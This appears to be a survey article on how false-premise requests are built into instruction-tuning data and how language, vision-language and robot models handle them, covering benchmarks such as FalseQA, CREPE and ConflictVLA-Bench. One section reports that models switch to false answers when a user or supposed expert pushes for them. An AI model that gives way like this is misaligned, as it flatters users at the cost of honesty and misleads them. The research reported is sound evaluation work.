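# False Premises in Instruction Tuning: How the Training Data Is Built and What Language and Robot Models Learn From It

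## What a false premise is and how to tell whether a model checks it

A false premise is something untrue that a question or an instruction assumes. "How many eyes does the sun have?" assumes that the sun has eyes. "Bring me the red mug", spoken to a robot in a kitchen without a mug, assumes that there is one. A person who saw that there was no mug would say so. Language models and robot models often answer or act anyway. To change this, developers have added false-premise requests to the training data, each with the response they want. Models trained on this data may learn to compare the premise with the world, or they may learn only what bad requests tend to look like.

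### Presupposition and accommodation

In linguistics and philosophy, a presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many words and phrases that trigger presuppositions, including phrases with "the" and verbs such as "stop". For example, "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. The usual test is whether the assumption remains when you negate the sentence or turn it into a question. "Don't bring me the red mug" still assumes that there is a red mug.

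*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) defines false premises in questions precisely enough to build a dataset. It writes a fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, and treats a question as a request for a missing part. "How many eyes does the sun have?" becomes ⟨⟨sun, has property, eye⟩, quantity, ?⟩. The inner triple is complete, so the question assumes it is true. Because that triple is false, the question has a false premise. "Does the sun have eyes?" has no false premise, since it asks whether the triple is true without assuming it.

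Listeners normally let presuppositions pass. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) called this the rule of accommodation. When someone says something that requires a presupposition the conversation does not yet contain, the presupposition becomes part of the conversation at that moment, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects. If someone says that all Fred's children are asleep, everyone then takes it that Fred has children. Adding "and Fred has children" sounds odd because that is already settled.

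According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accommodation works only for information that is neither contentious nor remarkable. The premise that the sun has eyes fails this condition. The premise that a kitchen contains a red mug meets it, which in one respect makes it the harder case, because a cooperative listener would accept it without a thought. Lewis contrasted conversation with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not change the count to four. A robot's workspace is like baseball in this respect, because mentioning a mug can make it part of the conversation without there being one on the shelf.

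Language models also tend to accommodate false presuppositions. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) uses two sets of German prompts with false presuppositions, both taken from earlier studies in which models frequently accepted the presupposition. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites 2023 work in which even models trained for the task had trouble identifying and refuting such assumptions.

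### Four faults that datasets mix

A premise is false in the ordinary sense when it conflicts with what people know or can see, and the useful response is to correct it.

A premise can also lack support in the source without being false. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gives the example of a passage about the Normans. Asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model replies that the passage does not say. Told "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", it multiplies and answers 4,800, although neither figure is in the passage. Madiraju also attached invented details to arithmetic problems and tested four models on them. The models flagged the question as unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the detail was a number they could use than when it was irrelevant to the calculation, such as a birthplace. Madiraju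 grants that computing with a figure the asker supplies is a legitimate "if so, then" answer, and cooperative in Lewis's sense. It is an error when the answer is supposed to rest on the source alone.

A request with missing information differs from one with a false premise because it need not contain anything untrue. If someone says "Move that over there" without pointing and with no earlier conversation, the model should ask what they mean. Hu and colleagues deliberately left such cases out of their dataset. They note that most unanswerable questions in older benchmarks can't be answered because the accompanying text leaves something out, whereas their own questions are misleading.

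An action can also be impossible when everything the instruction mentions is present. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) told simulated robots to "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red" with both objects in view.

An instruction is unsatisfiable when no action can fulfil it in the given scene, because an object is missing, the action is impossible or the demands conflict. Some unsatisfiable instructions also have a false premise, such as the request for the absent mug. "Eat the cream cheese" is unsatisfiable even though its premise, that the cream cheese exists, is true. "Turn off the monitor" has a false premise when the monitor is already off, but it is not unsatisfiable, because the speaker already has what they want.

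Authors disagree about which of these cases to call a "false premise". *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the robot benchmark RoboAbstention, uses the term only for the monitor case, in which the requested state already holds. It classifies a request for a rubber duck that is not in the scene as a "missing referent", and has separate classes for ambiguity, missing detail, impossible actions and contradictions. The navigation benchmark *VLN-NF* (2026) is entirely about absent objects. Its false-premise instructions send the agent to a room for something that is not there, and the agent has to explore before it can conclude that the object is missing.

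Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) use the broadest definition in *ConflictVLA-Bench*. A task has a "premise conflict" when no execution could simultaneously satisfy the instruction's premises and demands, the facts of the starting scene and the physical limits of the objects. This includes contradictions, absent objects, false spatial relations and impossible actions. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) instead divides "non-executable" commands into visual attributes that nothing in the scene has, absent objects, impossible motions and nonsense. Because definitions differ, "false premise" scores on RoboAbstention and *VLN-NF* are not comparable. The first measures how well a model reads the state of an object, and the second measures how well an agent establishes that an object is absent.

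### The models and their training

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained model on pairs of requests and desired responses. To teach a model to object to faulty requests, developers add pairs in which the desired response corrects the request, asks about it or declines it.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, so it can object in words. Robot developers also use VLMs as planners that turn an instruction and a camera image into a list of steps. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements directly. Many VLAs cannot reply that there is no mug, so the closest they can come to objecting is to hold still. Abstention means declining to answer or act, asking for clarification, or reporting that a target was not there. False abstention means declining a request whose premise is true.

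How a VLA uses its instruction is uncertain. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests, based on the narrow range of wording in the training data, that language may serve mainly as a task identifier. The instruction would then select a learned routine, as a button would, without giving the model a description to compare with the scene.

### Checking a premise and recognising a cue

Premise checking means comparing the premise with general knowledge, a text, an image or a scene to decide whether to comply. A surface cue is a feature of the wording or input format that predicts the right response in the training data without any such comparison. A model can score high by relying on either, so a high score alone does not show that it checks premises.

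If every faulty instruction in a dataset asks for an elephant and every sound one asks for a household object, a model can score 100% by declining whenever the word "elephant" occurs, without using the scene. A test can prevent this by using two scenes, one with only a mug and one with only a plate, and asking for the mug and the plate in each. Each request is then sound in one scene and faulty in the other, so the model has to use the scene to get all four cases right.

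| | "Bring me the mug" | "Bring me the plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A: only a mug | comply | decline |
| Scene B: only a plate | decline | comply |

Only a rule that combines the words with the image can score above 50%. A rule that uses only the words must give the same response to "Bring me the mug" in both scenes, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true for the plate. A rule that uses only the image must treat both instructions alike within a scene, so it also scores 50%, as does a model that always complies or always declines.

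The arithmetic extends to less tidy datasets. If instruction *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the items and its premise is true in a share *p*ᵢ of its scenes, the best rule that uses only the words scores

Σ *w*ᵢ · max(*p*ᵢ, 1 − *p*ᵢ).

The sum is 100% with the elephants, because every *p*ᵢ is 0 or 1, and 50% in the table, because every *p*ᵢ is one half. If each instruction is sound in nine scenes out of ten, a model can still score 90% while ignoring the scene.

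A model can also get the answer from the image alone. In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave a robot model an extra component that predicts whether the instruction fits the scene. All the negative examples in its training data came from one family of scenes, and all the positive ones came from elsewhere. The component learned to recognise the scenes. It blocked every trial, including those with feasible instructions, and its explanations cited objects the instruction had never mentioned. Yang and colleagues then added feasible instructions in the same scenes and reduced the weight of this training signal. After these changes, the component blocked 166 of 180 mismatched trials and passed all 20 feasible ones. The scene is no longer a cue, but the wording may still be one, because the mismatched instructions came from different task collections than the feasible instructions added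 in those scenes.

Work on question answering suggests that a dataset needs more than a few balancing examples. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT, an early language model, on reading-comprehension sets of 4,000 to 5,000 questions. They varied the share of counterexamples, meaning questions on which a given shortcut fails. For the shortcut of taking the answer from the first sentence, the model did equally well with and without the shortcut's help once counterexamples made up 70% of the set. The share was 80% for relying on a word in the answer options that correlates with being right, and 90% for preferring the option that overlaps most with the text. For two other shortcuts, matching the question to the most similar sentence and matching the type of answer, the model still did better with the shortcut's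 help at almost every share.

These figures should not carry over directly to a choice between complying and declining. A shortcut that works half the time beats guessing when a model picks among four options or the many phrases of a passage, but it is no better than guessing when there are only two choices. The share of counterexamples matters in both settings, as does the particular shortcut, so a developer who reports only that a dataset "includes" balanced cases should also have reported their share.

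### Tests that separate the two

The simplest test removes part of the input. If a model that receives only the questions, or only the images, can still sort sound requests from faulty ones, the data contain a cue. Shinoda and colleagues recall that multiple-choice reading tests have this flaw, since models can beat chance on them from the answer options alone. Researchers can also test a trained model by blanking the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions about a picture with an all-black image. A mirage is an answer given as if the image supported it when the image is blank or is not the one asked about. Passing the blank-image test is weak evidence that a model checks premises, because it can learn to recognize an all-black image without learning to interpret pictures.

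Whether a model should change its behaviour also depends on which part of the input has changed. *LA4VLA* (2026) keeps short movement commands such as "transport the object horizontally to the left" fixed while removing, mismatching or contradicting the visual input. "Left" means the same direction in any scene, so a change in the robot's direction suggests that the image was determining it. In the red mug example, by contrast, the robot's behaviour should change when the mug disappears.

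A matched pair is two examples that differ only in the change that makes the premise true in one and false in the other. Hu and colleagues had annotators correct each false-premise question with a minimal edit, so "List a software that is developed by Edison" was paired with the same request about Bill Gates. This guards against a model that relies on the annotators' style, but not fully against one that has learned to distrust the name Edison. Guarding against that requires two more questions, about a phonograph instead of software, so that each name appears in one true premise and one false one.

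In robot tests, pairing each faulty instruction with a sound one also helps explain failures. A robot that doesn't deliver an absent mug may not have tried, or it may have tried to fetch the mug and failed. Hou and colleagues therefore examine failures on a faulty instruction only where the same model succeeded on its sound counterpart from the same starting state. Sound instructions also show whether a model refuses regardless of the premise. All 6,069 instructions in the benchmark by Yeke and colleagues call for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

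A model can pass a test built from familiar sentences and objects by memorizing the answers. It could store the four cells of the mug-and-plate table and know nothing about forks. This is why tests also use unseen wording and unseen kinds of fault, and a model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, to hold still when the instruction was empty, a random string or one of eight vague sentences. Given six new vague sentences, the robot completed no task. Given ordinary-looking instructions that named absent objects, it started moving every time and completed some task in 66–70% of trials, against 63.5% for a comparison model without the extra training. The model had learned to recognize text that doesn't look like an instruction, but a test of new wording alone would have made it seem to check whether the named objects were present.

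Hou and colleagues point out that a contradictory instruction contains all the evidence of its fault, so a model can check it properly from the words alone. Success on contradictions is therefore no evidence that a robot will notice a missing mug, which requires looking at the scene.

The most direct way to test whether a model checks a premise is to keep the instruction or question the same and change the scene or image so that the premise becomes false. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a set of altered simulated robot tasks, includes a case in which the instruction asks for the salad dressing after the experimenters have removed it. The robot still reaches for the spot where the bottle usually stands and closes its gripper on air. Ahmed and colleagues apply the same test to VLMs by showing each question with four images: the right one, a black one, one from another domain, and a different image from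 the same domain, such as another patient's chest radiograph. The same-domain swap is the strictest test because neither the question nor the general look of the image reveals the mismatch. However, the substitute may happen to show what the question asks about. An audit of 3,000 such training pairs found two in which it plausibly did.

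## Why ordinary training leaves premises unchecked

Most training data contain only requests that make sense. Each question comes with a picture that contains the answer, and each robot instruction comes with a recording of a robot carrying it out. Complying is therefore always better than objecting, so training never corrects a model for complying. Even a model that reads its images well can learn to name the colour of a mug without learning to check whether there is a mug.

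Worse, the model may learn to disregard one of its inputs altogether, a possibility that two results from information theory address. Such a model or robot cannot detect a request for a missing mug, because it disregards either the image, which shows that the mug is missing, or the instruction, which contains the request.

### What a model loses by ignoring the image

Ahmed and colleagues start from the usual training loss for a VLM. For each example, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and training lowers the average. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. No model can get its average loss below H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when one knows both the question and the image. A model that ignores the image can get down to H(A|Q), the uncertainty that remains when one knows only the question. Ignoring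 the image therefore costs

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q),

which is the information the image adds to the question.

The proof uses the standard result that, for any given input, the average loss equals the entropy of the correct answers plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers. The best model with access to the image therefore matches these frequencies for each combination of question and image, while the best model without it matches them for each question.

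Suppose a dataset often includes the question "What colour is the banana?", and the picture always shows the answer. If half the bananas are yellow and half are green, a model that ignores the picture has an average loss of at least 1 bit per question. If 90% are yellow, that minimum falls to 0.47 bits. If all of them are yellow, it falls to zero, so a model can have a perfect loss without ever learning to find the banana.

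How much the image adds depends heavily on the kind of question. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on 4,751 questions from ten collections, once with the image and once without. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, average accuracy was 12% without the image and 89% with it. On MedXpertQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, it was 41% without the image and 43% with it. At least one of the five models answered correctly without the image on 46% of all questions, but lucky guesses account for much of that figure. On the multiple-choice questions the share was 61%, whereas at least one of five models guessing at random would have been right on 70%. Accuracy also only roughly approximates I(A;V|Q), which the study did not measure.

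When I(A;V|Q) is small, a model that uses the image and one that ignores it have nearly the same loss. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove training will produce a model that ignores the image. They expect it to tend toward one because developers build VLMs on language models already trained extensively on text. The language part can predict answers well from the question from the start, which leaves little error for the visual part to learn from.

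### Inputs the loss never touches

Ordinary training data pairs every question with the image it is about. However informative those images are, the loss never depends on what the model would say about a blank image or another patient's radiograph. Two models that agree on all the training data therefore have the same loss, even if one declines to answer when the image is blank and the other describes a fracture.

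The model still has to produce something. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a|q,∅) = ∫ p(a|q,v) p̂(v|q) dv

Here ∅ stands for the missing image, and p̂(v|q) is the model's learned estimate of which images go with question q. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the model gives roughly the answer that kind of image would have supported. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given only a black image and asked where the colon is most prominent "from this view", placed it in the upper right quadrant. The formula is an assumption about how models answer when the image is missing and does not follow from the loss. It would explain why earlier researchers found that mirages are biased towards alarming medical findings, since images tend to be collected because they show something noteworthy.

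The same reasoning applies when the picture is fine but the request assumes something false about it. If no training example asks about a mug in a kitchen without one, the loss doesn't determine how the model responds to that request. A model may still object. When the five models above got questions about text in photographs but not the photographs themselves, they acknowledged that the image was missing about half the time on average. But further training on valid examples can weaken this habit. After Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on valid examples alone, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%.

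### What a robot loses by ignoring the instruction

Robot data have the opposite imbalance, because a recording contains many camera frames and usually a single instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, turn this into a bound that mirrors the one for images, following an argument from BayesVLA, an earlier paper of theirs. Write ℓ for the instruction, v for what the camera shows and a for the action. If the scene nearly determines the instruction, then H(ℓ|v) ≤ ε for some small ε. The instruction cannot reveal more about the right action than there was uncertainty about the instruction to begin with, so

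I(a;ℓ|v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|v,a) ≤ H(ℓ|v) ≤ ε.

A policy, meaning the learned rule that turns inputs into movements, therefore loses at most ε by ignoring language. In an example from Xu and colleagues, when a drawer is in view, the instruction is very probably to open or close it. That leaves at most about 1 bit of uncertainty about the instruction, and seeing whether the drawer is already open would usually remove even that.

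If each layout of objects in the data goes with exactly one task, the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene, H(ℓ|v), is 0 bits, and a policy loses nothing by ignoring the instruction. If ten equally likely tasks share one layout, the uncertainty is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Unequal shares bring it closer to zero. For some real-robot tests in *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others in the same scene, to imitate the usual bias of robot data. These proportions leave only 0.53 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1.58 bits if the three tasks were equally common.

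These figures apply to the start of a recording. Once the arm is moving toward the stove, the task is clear from the image. If ten tasks share a layout but look different after the first tenth of each recording, the average over all frames is only about 0.33 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction can then have a low average loss and still pick the wrong task at the start, when it has to choose.

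This bound, too, describes what would be enough for a policy to do well in training, which may differ from what it learns. Xu and colleagues argue that gradient descent favours the vision-only solution because it is simpler, which is plausible but unproved. Their remedy is to train the movement-generating part of the model on images alone before adding language. In a simulated pick-and-place test with unfamiliar objects, this raised success to 84%, from 56% when the same design was trained in one stage, which gives their argument some support. All the instructions were feasible, so the test measured how well the model follows instructions, not whether it checks them.

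### Robots that do the task they were trained on

LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, offers a way to test this account. It has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each task. In the Goal suite all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction shows which one to perform. In the other suites the scene gives more away. Fang and colleagues removed the instruction and measured how often three VLAs still completed the task:

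| Success without an instruction (%) | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

With the instruction, all three models succeed in 85% to 99% of trials in every suite. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 score almost exactly 10% on the Goal suite, as would a policy that always performed the same one of its ten tasks. The results for π0 fit the account less well, since it loses most of its success even where the scene is informative. The models were not trained on empty instructions, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

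Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 new tasks in LIBERO's scenes. The tasks are feasible but differ from the trained ones, for example by requiring the robot to move an object that had only been part of the background. The robots mostly did the trained task instead. π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 31% of trials and the object from the trained task in 66%. It completed the new task in 13% of trials and the trained one in 61%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the trained one in 79%.

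Lack of skill explains only part of this. When Fang and colleagues removed the object from the trained task and left the new instructions as they were, average success across the three models doubled from 20% to 40%. The instruction also had some influence that the scene overrode. Fang and colleagues computed the robot's movement with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without), with ω greater than 1.

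π0.5 touched the named object in 46% of trials instead of 31% when a separately trained vision-only model supplied a_without. A few extra demonstrations also helped on four real-robot tasks that competed with a well-practised one. π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of these four tasks, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each, and 22 of 40 with two. This is what one would expect if the problem is that instructions rarely matter in the training data, although 40 trials is a small sample.

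Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found an even stronger tendency to perform the trained task. They took scenes from LIBERO's Object suite and changed only the object named in the instruction, to another that was visible and within reach. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two "world-action models", which also learn to predict how the scene will look as the robot moves. Depending on the model, the robot went to the object from the original instruction in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and to the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 went to the original object in 81% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94%.

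The new word does reach the model's internal representations. Jiang and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the representations of the instruction in π0.5 and GR00T, and these identified the requested object almost perfectly. The classifiers used the part of the model that processes the instruction's own words, so the result shows that the word was not lost, but not that the model had matched it to an object on the table. Other measurements suggest that the match is weak. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the attention from the target word stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it. Fine-tuning on robot data also made the representations vary more with the scene and less with the requested object. Jiang and colleagues note that none of this establishes a cause.

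In these two studies, every requested object was present. The results still matter for false premises, because a robot that does not look for the barbecue sauce when it is on the table will not find out when it is missing. *LIBERO-PRO* contains the observations closest to a false-premise test. Its robot closed its gripper on air after the salad dressing was removed. When the experimenters replaced the dressing with a tin of alphabet soup but still asked for the dressing, the robot grasped the soup. When they left the dressing in place and changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd", it fetched the dressing along nearly the same path as before. These observations describe individual runs and do not include success rates.

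VLAs do respond to language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98% to 65% in the Object suite and from 98% to 12% in the Goal suite. The drop was again larger where the scene reveals less about the task. But a model can react to strange wording without checking the premise, so tests with truly impossible instructions are difficult to interpret.

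### ConflictVLA-Bench: faulty instructions in familiar scenes

Hou and colleagues built ConflictVLA-Bench to test such instructions. They extracted the objects, the goal and the relevant spatial and physical constraints from each of LIBERO's 40 tasks, then rewrote the instruction to introduce a fault without changing the scene. After automatic checks, people inspected every case and removed any in which the fault was not real, for example because the supposedly missing object was in the scene. This left 1,413 faulty instructions, each linked to its original LIBERO task. Hou and colleagues ran each one with and without an added request to check the premises, which makes 2,826 test tasks.

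The faults are of four types: self-contradictions, absent objects or destinations, false spatial relations and physical impossibilities. Within each type, an instruction has one or several steps and one or several faults.

Eight VLAs attempted every faulty task and its sound counterpart from the same five starting positions. The middle column below shows the share of runs of faulty tasks in which the robot still completed the original LIBERO task. These figures are for instructions without the added request to check.

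| Model | Success on the sound instruction (%) | Original task completed despite the fault (%) | Early similarity to the sound run, failed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 0.761 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 0.694 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 0.740 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 0.845 |
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 0.653 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 0.750 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 | 0.734 |
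| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 | 0.806 |

Most of the models completed the original task in more than half of the faulty runs. On average, the eight models did so in 70% of runs with a self-contradictory instruction and 64% of runs where the instruction named something absent. The second figure is more worrying because a contradictory instruction may still include the original request. Completion was lower for false spatial relations (51%) and physical impossibilities (47%). Individual models differed widely from these averages. π0-FAST, for example, completed the original task in 69% of runs with a false spatial relation and 21% with a physical impossibility.

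Hou and colleagues argue against treating the lower completion rates as a partial success and OpenVLA as the most cautious model, because a failed run may be a fumbled attempt rather than a refusal. They therefore looked more closely at the failed runs whose sound counterparts had succeeded.

Three measurements describe how the robot moved. The first compares how far the gripper closed in on the original target in the two runs. The second is how much smaller the robot's movements became. The third, trajectory similarity, is calculated by aligning the gripper's two paths and taking exp(−d/10 cm), where d is the average distance between aligned points. Identical paths score 1, and paths 10 cm apart on average score 0.37.

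In the failed runs, the gripper still covered, on average, 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original target, depending on the model. The robots reduced the size of their movements by only 13% to 37%. Over the first 20 actions, the average similarity between the failed and usual paths was between 0.65 and 0.85. For a single run, a score of 0.65 means the paths were about 4 cm apart, and 0.85 means less than 2 cm. Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence. It does not describe every failure, since the scores varied widely from run to run. Some of the early similarity is also unavoidable, because both runs start from the same position and the arm can move only a short distance in 20 actions. Comparing the opening movements of two unrelated tasks would show how much. The approach to the target is better evidence because it covers the whole run.

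The benchmark also does not show why completion falls. Hou and colleagues keep the scene fixed and change the wording, so a faulty instruction is both impossible and less familiar than the sound one. Unfamiliar wording alone can lower success by a similar amount. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names in Goal instructions with random nouns, π0.5's success on the original tasks fell by 16.5 percentage points, compared with a drop of 17.3 points on ConflictVLA-Bench. The two tests use different tasks, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Testing feasible instructions with equally unusual wording would help separate the two explanations.

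Asking the robot to check the premises made little useful difference. Hou and colleagues added text to both faulty and sound instructions telling the model to examine the premises and hold back if it found a conflict. With this text, OpenVLA's completion of the original task fell by 5.4 percentage points in faulty runs, but its success on sound instructions fell by 20.2 points. For π0-FAST, the falls were 20.8 and 38.8 points. Both models therefore lost more on the instructions they should have followed. None of the eight models changed in the intended direction on all four measures of movement: closeness to the target, early similarity, overall similarity and size of movement. This is probably because the models learned to act on short task commands, so a sentence about premises is unfamiliar text.

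### Text models under a false suggestion

A text model has no scene to look at, so it has to compare a premise with what it learned in training. It therefore matters how consistently its answers reflect that knowledge when a user implies something else. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered a true and a false answer, and the prompt favored the false one. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly without this pressure.

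The models switched to the false answer in 55% of cases when a supposed expert argued for it, in 47% when the user claimed to be very sure of it, and in 17% when the user claimed to be very unsure. Mentioning the user's status without endorsing an answer changed fewer than 1% of answers.

De Marez and colleagues separate two things that determine whether a model gives way. The truth margin is how strongly it prefers the true answer before any pressure:

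S₀ = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer).

The push is how far the suggestion lowers the margin, and the model switches its answer when the push exceeds the starting margin. For example, a model with a margin of 3 switches after a push of 4, but a model with a margin of 6 does not switch after a push of 5, even though that push is larger.

They then compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions from the same developers, whatever the tuning data contained. On identical items, the share of switched answers fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. When each model faced the kind of pressure that worked best on it, the tuned model was more robust in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and tuning sometimes seriously harmed small models. Tuned models switched less often because their margins were larger, by a median of 10.75. Relative to the spread of its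 own margins, a tuned model moved about as far under pressure as its base version did. Tuning therefore increased the models' confidence in the facts but did not make them noticeably better at resisting suggestions.

This is only indirectly relevant to false premises, because De Marez and colleagues asked the models to choose between a true claim and a false one, which made the disputed claim the subject of the question. "How many eyes does the sun have?" instead assumes that the sun has eyes and asks only for the number. A model could assign very high confidence to the claim that the sun has no eyes and still not use that information when answering.

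*Hey, wait a minute* (2025) tested whether models respond to the main point of a sentence or to side material, such as a clause beginning with "who" that adds a remark about someone. Models were more likely to respond to the main point, and with these side clauses the tendency was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. Side remarks are not presuppositions, but normal replies pass over both, so a model that has learned to reply normally will tend to do the same.

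People say "wait a minute" to interrupt and object to something a speaker has taken for granted. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) starts the model's reply with "Wait a minute" and lets the model continue, a technique from earlier work by Cheng and colleagues. On samples of 500 information-seeking prompts per model and language, this could increase how often models objected to false statements. In English, some models then objected as often as they did when asked directly to verify the statement. Those models had the knowledge they needed but did not use it when answering normally.

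## How false-premise questions are written for text models

Hu and colleagues also found in early tests that models failed to use facts they had learned, and proposed training the models on examples of people objecting to false premises. Whoever writes such examples has to check that the premises are false, and should keep the style of the questions from revealing which ones are faulty.

Style is harder to rule out as a cue in text-only questions than in questions about images. Ahmed and colleagues could black out a picture to test whether a model needed it. A text-only question has no such input to remove, because the facts needed to check its premise have to come from the model itself. A model that correctly separates false-premise questions from the rest may be using those facts, or it may have learned that false-premise questions tend to be oddly worded.

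### Writing questions by hand

Hu and colleagues began building their FalseQA dataset by thinking up 29 false-premise questions and sorting them into eight types of error and six question formats. Twenty annotators then wrote questions of these types. Each annotator received a word and a short sentence about it for inspiration, but could skip the word or leave it out of the question. The instructions asked for grammatical questions with obviously false premises, spread evenly over the types.

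The most common error, at 23%, is giving something a property it lacks ("How long has the Sun been transparent?"). Other errors include an impossible action ("How far can a fish walk on the street?"), an event that never happened ("When did Zuckerberg start Google?") and a position beyond the end of a list ("What is the 50th largest province in China?").

The annotators next changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true, and answered the new version. They also had to explain what was wrong with the original, beyond denying the premise. This produced 2,365 pairs: 1,187 for training, 491 for validation and 687 for testing.

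The premises are meant to be obviously false, so annotators can check them without a reference book. They already know, for example, that tigers don't lay eggs. But this check misses some mistakes, including premises that are treated as false but are true. Walking catfish do cross roads in Florida, and carbon dioxide does contain oxygen, although "Why carbon dioxide is composed of oxygen?" counts as a false-premise question. Explanations can also contain errors. The one for a question about a tennis match in the 1200s is that modern tennis did not exist in the 12th century, but the 1200s were the 13th century.

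Pairing each false-premise question with a corrected version removes some cues that a model could use to tell them apart. Length is little help, for example, because the false-premise questions average 10.6 tokens and the corrected versions 10.4. But the corrections are not always minimal. "What was the place where the tennis match was launched in the 1200s?" became "What was the place where the French Open was held in 2021?", which changes the event, the verb and the date. A model could get that pair right because matches are not usually "launched".

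Obvious falsehoods also combine words that seldom occur together, such as "fish" and "walk". Hu and colleagues note that such premises are rare in natural text. A model that only detects unusual combinations could therefore do well on FalseQA. This is arguably a crude kind of knowledge, since the words seldom occur together because fish seldom walk. But it fails when a true premise is surprising, as with the catfish that can walk, or when a false one sounds familiar.

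### Collecting questions that people really asked

In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) argue that questions written to contain false premises differ from those that come up naturally. They took their questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One person asked how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The question wrongly assumes that both forces act on the same object.

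Annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment. They discarded questions that were too subjective or personal, and marked a false presupposition if the comment pointed one out. They then wrote out the false presupposition and a correction. Two annotators worked on each question, and a third settled disagreements. The dataset has 8,466 labelled questions, 26% of which contain a false presupposition. The 3,462 training questions come from older posts than the test questions.

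Annotators who rely on upvoted comments don't have to search the web, but they copy the commenters' mistakes into the labels. CREPE lists "light bounces off objects" as a false presupposition because a comment says that an atom absorbs the photon, but physics teachers describe reflection that way. Yu and colleagues also had people judge questions using web searches instead of the comment. These people scored 70.9 on a measure that averages performance on the two labels, compared with 85.1 for people who saw the comment. Of 44 errors made without the comment, 34% came from ambiguity, 23% from inconsistent information on the web and 11% from a wrong label in the dataset.

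The wording of a question also hints at whether its premise is false. A classifier trained on the questions alone scored 66.9, while random guessing scored 47.8. Adding passages from Wikipedia did not help (66.3). Yu and colleagues attribute the question-only result to bias in the distribution of questions. The classifier was a pretrained language model, so part of the result may instead come from facts it learned in pretraining.

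Hu and colleagues considered using naturally occurring questions but rejected them. They argue that false premises are rare in existing text and that annotators can believe the same false premise as the asker. The measured rate depends on the source of the questions and on what counts as a false premise. Yu and colleagues found false premises in fewer than 5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a heavily filtered collection of Google searches. Another team counted 10% on the same Reddit forum, because it left out questions whose premises the commenters rejected only in part.

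(QA)², a test set by Kim and colleagues, uses popular search-engine queries, some with doubtful assumptions and some without. Such queries are short and about common topics, so a model's answers to them are weak evidence of how it handles obscure topics.

### Swapping a name in a stored fact

A program can make obscure questions in bulk from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. One triple is ⟨Imran Khan, relative of, Aamir Khan⟩, about two Indian actors. The program looks for someone who resembles Imran Khan, judging by how many properties the two entries share, and finds another actor, Ranbir Kapoor. It then puts each name into a template:

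- "What is the familial connection between Imran Khan and Aamir Khan?"
- "What is the familial connection between Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan?"

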